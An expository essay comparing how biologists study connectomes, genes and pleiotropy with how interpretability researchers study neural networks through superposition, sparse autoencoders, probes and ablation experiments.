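Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the female fly's nervous system this way without training or tuning it. They first tested 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour, and seven passed. For example, simulated sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter tastes suppressed it.

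The failures show what the diagram lacks. In a real fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the muscle for an emergency jump. In the simulation the signal did not get through, because the chemical synapses on this route make up only 0.5% of the target's input. Real flies also have an electrical junction there, which the diagram omits, and the signal passed when Minnick and colleagues added one by hand. In the simulation, a single odour also activated 68% of the neurons in one layer of the fly's learning centre, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. Cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its assumed value brought the figure into roughly the right range. The map included these connections but not their strengths, which is the same problem as with K and *n*.

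Minnick and colleagues also put the network in a simulated body, where it reached 95% of odour sources. When they shuffled the connections, it reached only 18%, which suggests that the real wiring contains a circuit for finding food. Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and disputes this in *The cyborg fly*. The simulation includes a rule, written by the researchers, that slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger. The brain affects this rule through one number, which stands for how attractive the odour is. With the rule switched off, the rebuilt fly did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the number held constant, flies with shuffled connections found about as much food as intact ones.

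The rebuilt fly reached an average of 22.8 of the 32 sources, compared with 30.25 for the original, so it missed the accuracy Muñoz Arias had required in advance. But the result still gives good reason to doubt that the wiring does the navigating. At most, the wiring seems to signal whether an odour is worth approaching.

Muñoz Arias also ran the male and female wiring diagrams in simulated bodies. The wiring produced several reflexes, such as resisting when something pushed a leg joint, but it did not keep the body upright, coordinate six legs or stabilise the fly in the air. Whether a single leg moved rhythmically depended on how the neurons were modelled. Many of the leg circuits produced a rhythm when the neurons' activity varied smoothly, but at most 5% of 4,320 runs did when the neurons fired separate pulses.

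Training can hide such gaps. In 2026 a company called Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, with a video of the brain controlling a virtual body, though its head of engineering conceded that the fly was "not a full blown copy". About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues posted a preprint on a project they had begun before it. They had trained a system to walk a virtual fly using a worm's connectome, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can walk a fly's body after enough training, walking is not evidence that a model accurately represents a fly. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the fly's wiring diagram as the layout of a trained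 controller.

The diagrams are still useful. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a simulation that predicted which neurons would set off rhythmic leg movements, including some downstream of a neuron nobody had tested. Experimenters then activated that neuron in living flies, and the legs moved rhythmically. A partial specification can help biologists choose which neurons to test, but they still have to check the predictions in living animals.

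### A network whose every case can be worked out

A small neural network shows what a complete specification looks like. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and has two neurons in the middle:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + *y*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1)

output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the usual rule that keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The −1 is a constant that training can set along with the weights. If each input is 0 or 1, there are four cases.

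| *x* | *y* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the table, the output is 1 only when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive-or. The formulas also give the output for inputs outside the table. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 each time the sum increases by 1. Inputs of 2 and 1 therefore give −1, so the network computes exclusive-or only when the inputs are zeros and ones.

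The wiring alone would not have revealed this. If the −2 were −1, the diagram would have the same lines with the same signs, but inputs of 1 and 1 would give 2 − 1 = 1. The network would then compute ordinary "or", which is true when at least one input is. Without its weights, a network's wiring diagram is as ambiguous as the repressor's, but anyone with the network's file has the weights.

### An evolved chip and its hidden connections

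A specification is complete only if nothing outside it affects the result. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, showed that a circuit diagram can fail this test badly. Thompson used a chip whose small logic cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits. The chip had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. A program tried random strings on the chip itself, kept those that did best, and mixed and mutated them over thousands of generations.

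The final circuit worked, but Thompson could not explain how from its diagram. Some of its cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet disabling them made the circuit perform worse. It also performed worse on a different part of the chip. The circuit apparently relied on physical side effects, perhaps tiny disturbances in the power supply or electrical fields between neighbouring cells. Chip designers normally work hard to keep such effects from changing how a circuit behaves. Thompson's program scored circuits only on their results, so a circuit could use any effect that improved its score.

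Natural selection works the same way. Any physical process that helps an animal survive can become part of how the animal works, whether or not biologists have included it in their diagrams. The worm's wireless chemical signals and the fly's electrical junctions are examples.

A trained network can use only the arithmetic it is given, not heat or stray electrical fields. Engineers routinely copy a network's weights to a different kind of chip, where it behaves almost identically. But computers round numbers, and in 2017 researchers at OpenAI evolved a network that relied on this rounding. With exact arithmetic, the network could only add and multiply by fixed numbers, which would severely limit what it could compute. It avoided this limit because some of its numbers were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The rounding follows published rules, so a researcher can reproduce the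 effect exactly, whereas Thompson could only guess at what was happening in the chip.

### What exact specification buys

The first benefit is perfect simulation. When a simulated fly falls over, the cause could be wrong connection strengths, missing chemicals or an unrealistic body. Muñoz Arias offers all three explanations for the lack of coordination and cannot choose between them. Researchers who copy an artificial network avoid this problem because the copy is the same network. If it behaves differently from the original, someone has made a mistake or changed the conditions.

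Experiments on neural networks are also repeatable. A researcher can run a network twice on the same text, alter one number the second time and attribute any difference to that change. In biology, by contrast, even two supposedly identical skin cells are never doing quite the same thing at a given moment, the genome biologist Wendy Bickmore told Quanta Magazine. Large networks are not perfectly repeatable by default, because fast chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and can occasionally change a word in the output. Researchers can fix the order if they accept a slower run.

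Both benefits require access to the weights. The companies behind the most capable models mostly keep them private, so an outside researcher often has to study a weaker model or rely on what the company reports.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that complete knowledge can be at the wrong level. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of a car's differential, the gears that let the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds in a corner. Quantum physics governs every atom in a differential, but a lecture on quantum fields wouldn't help someone who wants to know how the gears work. They argue that a person could similarly know everything about a model's weights, activations and training, and still be baffled when the model does something unexpected.

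Knowing a machine's exact specification is not the same as understanding it. Researchers have tried the methods of neuroscience on an old microprocessor whose wiring was fully known, and the results did not explain how it processed information. But the example of the differential understates how useful the lower-level description of a neural network is. The calculation needed to predict how a differential will turn from the physics of its atoms is far too large to do, whereas anyone with a network's weights and enough computing power can calculate its output for a given input by running it. If someone claims that a group of neurons tracks whether a sentence is a question, a researcher can test the claim on a million sentences within a day.

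Still, a million tests do not cover every case. The exclusive-or network has four possible inputs if only zeros and ones are allowed. A language model that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^100 possible inputs, or about 10^470. Nobody can list them all, so a claim about everything a model might do needs a description that covers many inputs at once, as "exclusive-or" covers the four rows of the table. That description was easy to find because logicians had named the function long before anyone built the network. Researchers have no existing names for most of what a language model computes, and the list of weights does not show which neurons belong together.

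## Finding the units that carry a function

To get beyond a list of parts, researchers look for units that each do one identifiable job. Biologists naturally start with genes and interpretability researchers with neurons, because these parts already have names, but neither reliably does just one job. One gene often affects several traits, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most traits also depend on many genes, and a network may need many neurons to represent one concept.

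### A gene named for a missing wing

In the 1970s biologists described a mutant fruit fly that lacked wing tissue and named the gene responsible Wingless. The same gene later turned up when Nusse and Varmus searched for the causes of breast cancer in mice, as they recall in *Three decades of Wnts* (2012). A virus that causes these tumours inserts its DNA into the mouse's genome more or less at random. If many tumours had viral DNA near the same place, a gene there was probably helping them grow.

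Nusse and Varmus started in 1980 with one tumour that had a single new copy of the virus. They then found many other tumours with a copy in the same stretch of about 30,000 DNA letters. A gene in that stretch, which they called int1, was active in tumours but not in normal breast tissue. Its sequence resembled nothing known at the time. In 1987 Nusse's group found that the fly's version of int1 was Wingless.

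The gene does much more than either discovery suggested. In fly embryos, it helps lay out the body's segments. In frog embryos, extra int1 produces a second body axis, and mice use the gene in the developing midbrain and in maturing male germ cells. Biologists merged the two names into Wnt, which now covers a family of genes. *The Roles of Secreted Wnt Ligands in Cancer* reports that an overactive Wnt pathway is closely linked to hereditary colorectal cancer in humans.

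Wnt proteins carry signals between cells, and their effect depends on which cell receives the signal and when. The science writer Philip Ball says that asking what Wnt genes do is a bit like asking what the word "in" means, according to a review of his book *How Life Works* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

### Why one gene has many effects

Biologists call this pleiotropy, and it has several causes. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease* distinguishes proteins that do one molecular job in several processes from proteins that do several molecular jobs. Losing even a single job can have many effects. People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, lack one chemical activity of one enzyme, and without treatment they develop mental, behavioural and physical symptoms.

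A gene can also affect one trait through another. For example, a variant that raises cholesterol will also show up in studies of heart disease. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* calls this mediated pleiotropy, and warns that some apparent pleiotropy is spurious, because doctors misdiagnose patients or because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, found that longer genes seem to affect more traits. A long gene has more places where a mutation can disable it, so more people carry such a mutation and its effects are easier to detect.

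Pleiotropy is when one gene affects several traits, so estimates of how common it is depend on what researchers count as one trait. In *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025) cite two analyses of the same large British health database. One sorted traits into broad domains and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the human genome. The other grouped traits that tend to occur together and found signs of it in 5.4%.

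### Neurons with unrelated triggers

*Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who had seen only the Korean examples might have called it the Korean neuron, much as biologists named the gene Wingless after the first effect they saw.

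Polysemantic neurons only loosely match pleiotropic genes, the biological counterpart Olah gives them. Researchers call a gene pleiotropic because of what it affects, but they usually call a neuron polysemantic because of what activates it. The Wnt genes also do a similar molecular job wherever they act, whereas nobody has found a comparable shared job that explains why one neuron responds to both citations and Korean text. A protein with several separate molecular functions would be a closer counterpart.

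Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to find which neurons represent a given feature. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is French, from a network's activations. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons, or just one. If the best single neuron responds to all the French text but also to other text, it may be polysemantic (representing several unrelated features), or it may represent something broader, such as Romance languages. If it responds only to French but misses much of it, it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns. A probe's score therefore isn't enough to show what a neuron represents, and the researcher has to look at more examples.

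Gurnee and colleagues found that the early layers of language models represent phrases such as "social security" with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each phrase. Each neuron in these combinations also responds to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, some neurons did seem dedicated to one broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that these neurons have only one meaning, because no available method could establish that.

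### Many genes for one trait

A trait can also depend on a huge number of genes, and height is the standard example. A large study in 2014 found 697 places in the genome with clear statistical links to height, which together explained only 16% of the variation between people. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) estimated that more than 100,000 variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, independently affect height. The median variant was associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm. *Beyond Mendel* (Tautz, Pallares and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent study of 5.4 million people, which found over 12,000 independent variants in segments that make up 21% of the genome.

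Boyle and colleagues found that variants in the few pathways relevant to a trait or disease contribute much less to it than geneticists had expected, and proposed the omnigenic model. In this model, a modest number of "core" genes affect a trait directly. But genes regulate one another so extensively that almost any other gene active in the relevant tissue slightly affects the core genes. These "peripheral" genes may outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more.

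Many genes with small effects can together account for most of the variation in a trait. A gene's contribution to that variation grows with the square of its effect, so a peripheral gene with a tenth of a core gene's effect contributes a hundredth as much, other things being equal. If there are more than 100 such peripheral genes for every core gene, the peripheral genes contribute more in total.

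Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, add that peripheral genes matter even more if they push many core genes in the same direction. Suppose a trait is the sum of the activity of 100 core genes, each with a variance of 1. If the genes vary independently, the trait has a variance of 100. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the 4,950 pairs add 2 × 4,950 × 0.1 = 990, bringing the variance to 1,090. More than 90% of the variance then comes from correlations between the core genes, and the genes that regulate them are the likely source of those correlations.

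Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues wrote the main critical reply, *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied* (2018). They agree that very many genes contribute to common diseases, but doubt that only a few are core. If a disease has many core genes, they argue, the omnigenic model becomes hard to distinguish from one with no core genes. They also think biologists know too little about most genes to call them irrelevant to a disease. They see no need for the word "omnigenic", because geneticists have long used an "infinitesimal" model in which every part of the genome has a tiny effect.

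In response to the last point, Liu and colleagues argue that the infinitesimal model doesn't predict how many variants there will be in practice, or how they act. They also tighten the definition of a core gene to one whose product affects the trait without acting through the regulation of another gene. This makes the idea clearer, but it doesn't show that core genes are few.

Later work supports parts of the model. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) found that peripheral genes often have coordinated effects on core genes. But *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* (2026) describes pleiotropy as mostly limited to groups of genes that work together, so a typical gene probably does not affect everything.

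Medical researchers can still find a good place to intervene without tracing every influence on a trait. A quantitative geneticist interviewed in *Challenges in understanding common disease* gives the example of statins. Many genes influence cholesterol and heart disease, and many of those genes have other effects, yet statins lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart disease.

"Height genes" could mean the genes with the largest effects on height or the genes that affect little else. Spence and colleagues separate a gene's importance for a trait, which is its squared effect, from its specificity, which is that importance divided by the gene's total importance across all traits. If a gene has an effect of 1 on height and none on anything else, its importance for height and its specificity are both 1. If another gene has an effect of 2 on each of five traits, including height, its importance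 for height is 4, but its specificity is only 4/20, or 0.2. The second gene matters more for height, though most people would more readily call the first one a height gene.

The usual methods for linking genes to a trait do not rank them by importance. Spence and colleagues compared two of these methods on 209 traits. One looks for common variants linked to a trait, and the other pools rare mutations that disable a gene. Only 26% of the genes found by the second method were in the regions of the genome that the first ranked highest. For height, the gene NPR2 ranked second when rare mutations were pooled, but its region ranked 243rd in the search for common variants. Pooling rare mutations favours genes specific to the trait. Studies of common variants can also pick out a gene with many functions, if a variant changes its activity only in the relevant tissue.

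### Three features in two dimensions

Almost any neuron in a language model may slightly affect a given output, which would be the closest parallel to the omnigenic model. Superposition is a separate idea, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible if the features overlap.

Imagine a layer with two neurons that has to represent three features of a text: whether it is French, whether it is legal and whether it is a recipe. The layer's activations are a pair of numbers, or a point on a flat surface. With one direction per feature, the three directions can be at most 120 degrees apart:

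French = (1, 0)

legal = (−0.5, 0.87)

recipe = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text has several features, the network adds their directions together. To read out a feature, it multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. For a text that is only French, the readouts are 1 for French and −0.5 each for legal and recipe. The −0.5s are interference, since the text is neither legal nor a recipe. A ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct readouts of 1, 0 and 0.

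A French legal text has activations of (0.5, 0.87) and readouts of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU keeps the two correct features, but at half their true strength. If the French feature has strength 1 and the legal feature only 0.4, the readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU removes the legal feature.

In this small example, a better readout can recover the true strengths of the features. It subtracts the lowest of the three original readouts from all of them and divides the results by 1.5, which turns 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7 into the correct values of 1, 0.4 and 0. This works whenever at least one feature is absent. But if all three are present at full strength, their directions cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them, so no readout can tell the two cases apart.

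Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, about 99% of the texts with any of them have exactly one, and all three occur together in one text in a million. If each appears in half of all texts, that rises to one text in eight.

Neither neuron in this layer has a clear meaning of its own. The first goes up for French and down for legal text and recipes, and the second goes up for legal text and down for recipes. Each feature is a definite direction, and none corresponds to a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn arrangements like this triangle when features are rare. When features were common, the networks tended to represent only the most important ones.

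Large networks have many more dimensions, so the interference between any two features is small. Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. The interference still adds up when many features are active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

Anyone who knows the three directions can easily decode the triangle. Researchers studying a real network have only the activations, and must work out both the directions and how many there are. They use sparse autoencoders to try to learn the directions from many examples.

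Researchers first run the network on a great deal of text and save the activations from one layer. For each set of activations *x*, the autoencoder calculates a long list of feature strengths, *f*, and then uses that list to rebuild the activations:

*f* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*)

rebuilt *x* = *Df* + *d*

Here *A*, *a*, *D* and *d* are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form what researchers call a dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce

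(the squared difference between *x* and rebuilt *x*) + λ × (the sum of the strengths in *f*)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features, each at low strength. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. They also have to limit the length of the directions in *D*, or the autoencoder could reduce the second term by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

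The result is a dictionary of directions and, for each piece of text, a short list of which ones are active and how strongly. These directions, called features, start out unlabeled, so a person or another language model labels each one from the texts that activate it. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and got more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most of the features were much easier to label than the neurons.

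However, the training target rewards a short description of the activations, which may not use the same features as the network. In the triangle, the autoencoder can describe a French legal text with two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But the text's activations, (0.5, 0.87), have length 1. If the dictionary has room for a fourth direction at 60 degrees, halfway between French and legal, the autoencoder can describe the text with one feature of strength 1, for a penalty of λ. Given enough French legal texts, training will favour adding "French legal text" to the dictionary, even though the network was built from only three features.

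### What the dictionaries miss

Sparse autoencoders leave part of a model's activations unexplained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. When OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructed ones, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

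Larger dictionaries capture more, but they also change the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that some features in a small dictionary split into several narrower features in a larger one. They also trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first, and it broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is as hard to say whether Einstein or the scientist is the real unit as it is to say what counts as one trait in biology. Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting numbers, and in one case only 30% of the features matched.

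In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying result. They applied the method to language models whose weights were still random, and the features scored about as well on standard automated tests of interpretability as features from trained models. One likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure, some of which remains after processing by random weights. Features of trained networks can still be meaningful, but a sensible label is poor evidence that the network learned the feature.

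*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They captured 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations in ways that matter, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the features that produced it.

Sparse autoencoders have also compared poorly with simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared them with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, including some with few examples or unreliable labels. The autoencoders did better on some tasks but gave no consistent advantage. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple probe detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and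 said it would give work on the autoencoders a lower priority.

These comparisons are a little unfair to the autoencoder, because a probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already wants to find. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Such discovery is closer to what reverse engineering requires, but it also makes misleading features hardest to notice.

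Researchers have since tried several alternatives. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer does. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found these features easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic used a version of the method to trace circuits in Claude. Other researchers instead train a language model to answer questions in English about another model's activations, as in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). This can be more convenient than searching through millions of features, but it does not produce a list of parts, and a fluent answer may still be wrong.

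### Physical parts and inferred parts

Biologists looking for units of function can start from physical boundaries. A protein is a molecule, a membrane separates a cell from its surroundings, and both exist whether or not anyone understands them. For about two decades after Nusse and Varmus found int1, nobody could produce a useful amount of its protein. But biologists knew there was a protein to isolate, and they succeeded in 2003.

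The features of a network have no such boundary. A neuron does, but it gets its role by chance during training. In the passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, Ball calls it "certainly meaningless" to ask what a node in a neural network does before training. Swapping the random starting weights of two neurons in the same layer could have swapped their roles. By contrast, a gene in a fertilised egg already encodes a protein whose chemistry evolution has shaped, even if its effect depends on the cell.

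Physical boundaries identify only some of the units biologists study, and biologists also have to infer larger units from data. In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) used measurements of gene activity from leukaemia cells to sort genes into 60 "programs" that tend to be active together. Like a sparse autoencoder, their method describes each cell as a combination of learned patterns, and the researchers chose the number of programs after preliminary analyses. But they could check the programs against physical evidence, and for 55 of the 60 they found at least one transcription factor that tends to bind near the program's genes and changes the program's activity when suppressed.

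Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because single neurons in the brain also respond to mixtures of things. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a type of sparse autoencoder that separates the activity of dopamine neurons into one part that tracks how valuable an event is and another that tracks how noticeable it is. Ba asks whether the parts such methods find are the true ones. A neuroscientist can at least change the reward an animal receives and check whether the "value" part changes with it. Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of check by changing the input or the activations, but first they need an idea of what the feature means.

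Networks do have one advantage over organisms. Superposition has a mathematical explanation that applies to any network with more features to represent than neurons, so a method that undid it in one model might work in others. Pleiotropy has many different causes, so a biologist who works out why Wnt affects both wings and tumours has learned little about why phenylketonuria has both mental and physical symptoms.

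But superposition may not explain every polysemantic neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can assign two features to one neuron even when it has enough neurons for all of them, because the random starting weights happened to favour that neuron for both. We can also know why features overlap without knowing what they are. For example, the one-line rule for decoding the triangle only works if you already know the three directions.

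## Recording activity and removing parts

Calling a neuron or a feature "French" is a guess about what it does. Researchers can check the guess by recording its activity on many texts, which shows what it responds to, and by changing or removing it, which shows what depends on it. Biologists run the same two kinds of experiment on nerve cells and genes. These experiments are much easier to run on a neural network, but even a perfect one can mislead researchers about what a part does.

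### A million neurons, twice a second

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists six advantages that interpretability has over neuroscience. The first is that interpretability researchers can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, without measurement noise, and can return to exactly the same neurons if they need more data.

Neuroscientists can record many neurons or record them quickly, but not both. In *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*, Demas, Manley and colleagues (2021) recorded about a million neurons at once in the cortex, the outer layer of a mouse's brain. They used mice whose neurons glow when calcium flows in, which happens after a neuron fires. They measured each neuron about twice a second, or five times a second when they recorded only about 200,000 neurons. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons,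 so even the larger recording covered less than 2% of them.

Calcium is also a slow stand-in for the electrical activity that neuroscientists want to measure. *Optimized two-photon microscopy enables voltage imaging at multiple depths* (Makin, 2026) describes a new microscope that detects voltage directly. It has recorded 180 neurons at once, while earlier voltage methods typically recorded about ten. When the researchers stimulated a mouse's whiskers, they saw neurons in a deeper layer of the cortex respond before those above them. Two measurements a second would probably have missed this order. The laser light heats the tissue, which limits how many neurons such a microscope can cover.

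Other methods involve different trade-offs. In *CortexCAM*, Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026) imaged more than 9,000 neurons in freely moving mice. Hair-thin electrodes can pick up the electrical pulses of hundreds of neurons. Larger totals often come from combining recordings from many animals. One international project recorded more than 620,000 neurons, according to the European Animal Research Association's *Hair-thin probes advance brain research across species*, but it used 139 mice, an average of about 4,500 neurons per mouse.

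This difference may shrink. The 2022 review *Multiregion neuronal activity* cites theoretical work suggesting that electrode arrays could someday record most of the neurons in the cortex. But recording more neurons does not by itself explain what they are doing. Alipasha Vaziri, whose lab built the million-neuron microscope, has found continuous activity in the mouse brain that is clearly distinct from noise. Asked what the mouse uses it for, Vaziri said "We still don't know", according to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*.

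### Connections, edits and shared specimens

Olah's second advantage is access to the weights, which the wiring diagrams of worms and flies don't include. Neuroscientists can, however, combine a wiring diagram with recordings from the same animal. Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* describes how researchers recorded almost 76,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. They then cut a cubic millimetre of its brain into thousands of slices to trace the connections, so any idea drawn from the map has to be tested on a different mouse.

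Image networks also have fewer distinct neurons to study, because they use the same weights at every position in a picture. Olah counts about 1,000 neurons in the early layers of the image network InceptionV1, compared with 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. A small team can study 1,000 neurons one by one. Language models also reuse their weights at every word, but a large one still has millions of distinct neurons, so this advantage matters less now than when Olah wrote about it.

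Researchers can also design an input to activate a particular neuron. A neuron that responds to photos of dogs might detect the whole head, an ear, fur or a common background feature. To find out, researchers start with an image of random noise and keep adjusting it to make the neuron more active. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron detects heads, and if only an eye appears, it probably detects eyes. Researchers usually add constraints that keep the image recognisable, and these affect the result. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training a network to predict a real neuron's responses, then designing images to increase the predicted response. But these images may contain details that increase the predicted response without affecting the real neuron.

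Changing a network is just as easy. Researchers have disabled neurons to remove trees from the pictures a network generates, and to make a game-playing program unable to detect one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. The closest tool in neuroscience is optogenetics, which uses light to activate or silence genetically modified neurons. Randi and colleagues used it to activate the worm's neurons one at a time, but activating every neuron in a mouse, in every combination of interest, is not feasible.

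Finally, everyone can study the same network. Anyone who downloads InceptionV1 can find the same car-detecting neuron, number 447 in layer 4c, whereas no two mice have the same neurons. This is a bigger advantage over neuroscience than over genetics. Yeast laboratories can exchange strains with nearly identical genomes, so a geneticist can usually repeat a colleague's knockout.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) adds two advantages to Olah's list. Researchers can have a full record of the inputs a network received during training, and they can calculate gradients, which show how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the weights.

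### Most yeast genes look dispensable

Removing a part often seems to do nothing. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and only about 1,000 of them are essential, according to *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects*. A yeast cell can lose any one of the other 5,000 and survive, at least in a laboratory, but this does not show that most of the genome is unnecessary.

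Biologists can learn more by disabling two genes at a time. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues used an automated system to cross yeast strains with different mutations and measure how well the offspring grew. They deleted non-essential genes completely. Deleting an essential gene would have killed the cell, so they used versions of essential genes that fail at high temperatures, and grew the yeast at a temperature where these genes still worked, but poorly.

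Geneticists measure an interaction by comparing the double mutant with what the two single mutants would lead them to expect:

ε = *f*(AB) − *f*(A) × *f*(B)

Here *f* is a strain's growth as a fraction of normal. Suppose yeast without gene A grows at 0.7 of the normal rate, and yeast without gene B at 0.8. If the genes act independently, yeast without both should grow at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Growth of only 0.3 would give ε = −0.26, a negative interaction, while growth of 0.7 would give ε = +0.14, a positive interaction. In the 0.7 case, losing B did no further harm, perhaps because both genes help build the same piece of machinery and losing A had already broken it.

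Costanzo and colleagues made about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. That is more than the number of possible pairs because they tested some pairs more than once or with several versions of a gene. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. By a stricter count, the average gene interacted negatively with 2% of the genes tested and positively with 1%. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

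*Distinct configurations of protein complexes and biochemical pathways* reports that negative interactions often occur because one gene backs up the other. But Costanzo and colleagues also found negative interactions between 63% of the pairs of essential genes whose proteins belong to the same complex, a group of proteins that work as a unit. These interactions occur because the cell can tolerate a slight fault in one protein of a vital complex but not in two, rather than because one gene backs up the other.

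The map was more informative when the researchers compared each gene's whole list of interactions with those of other genes. Nobody knew what an essential gene called YJR141W did, but its list resembled those of genes that help finish the ends of messenger RNA molecules. This suggested that YJR141W does the same, but confirming it took a separate laboratory experiment, in which cells with a faulty version of the gene had trouble with this step. About a fifth of the genes had few interactions, so the map revealed little about them. Costanzo and colleagues suspect that some of these genes matter only in environments other than the one in which growth was tested.

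### Two kinds of compensation

Some of yeast's resilience comes from backups already in place, such as families of similar genes, but cells can also respond to damage. In 2015 Rossi and colleagues compared two ways of disabling the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, which helps build blood vessels. Blocking the gene's messenger RNA caused severe defects, but mutating the gene itself caused no obvious ones. In the mutants, related genes had become more active. El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019) later found that the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA can trigger this response. A biologist who had tried only the mutation could have concluded that the gene does little.

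Neural networks can also tolerate the loss of parts. Barrett and colleagues describe experiments on image classifiers in which removing any one neuron usually had little effect on accuracy. Neurons that responded selectively to one class of image, such as a particular animal, were not much more important than neurons with no clear meaning. When researchers measured accuracy on the worst-affected class as well as average accuracy, they found that some selective neurons were critical to a single class, though many were unimportant even by this measure. Averaging over many classes can hide such an effect, much as growth in a rich broth can hide what a gene does.

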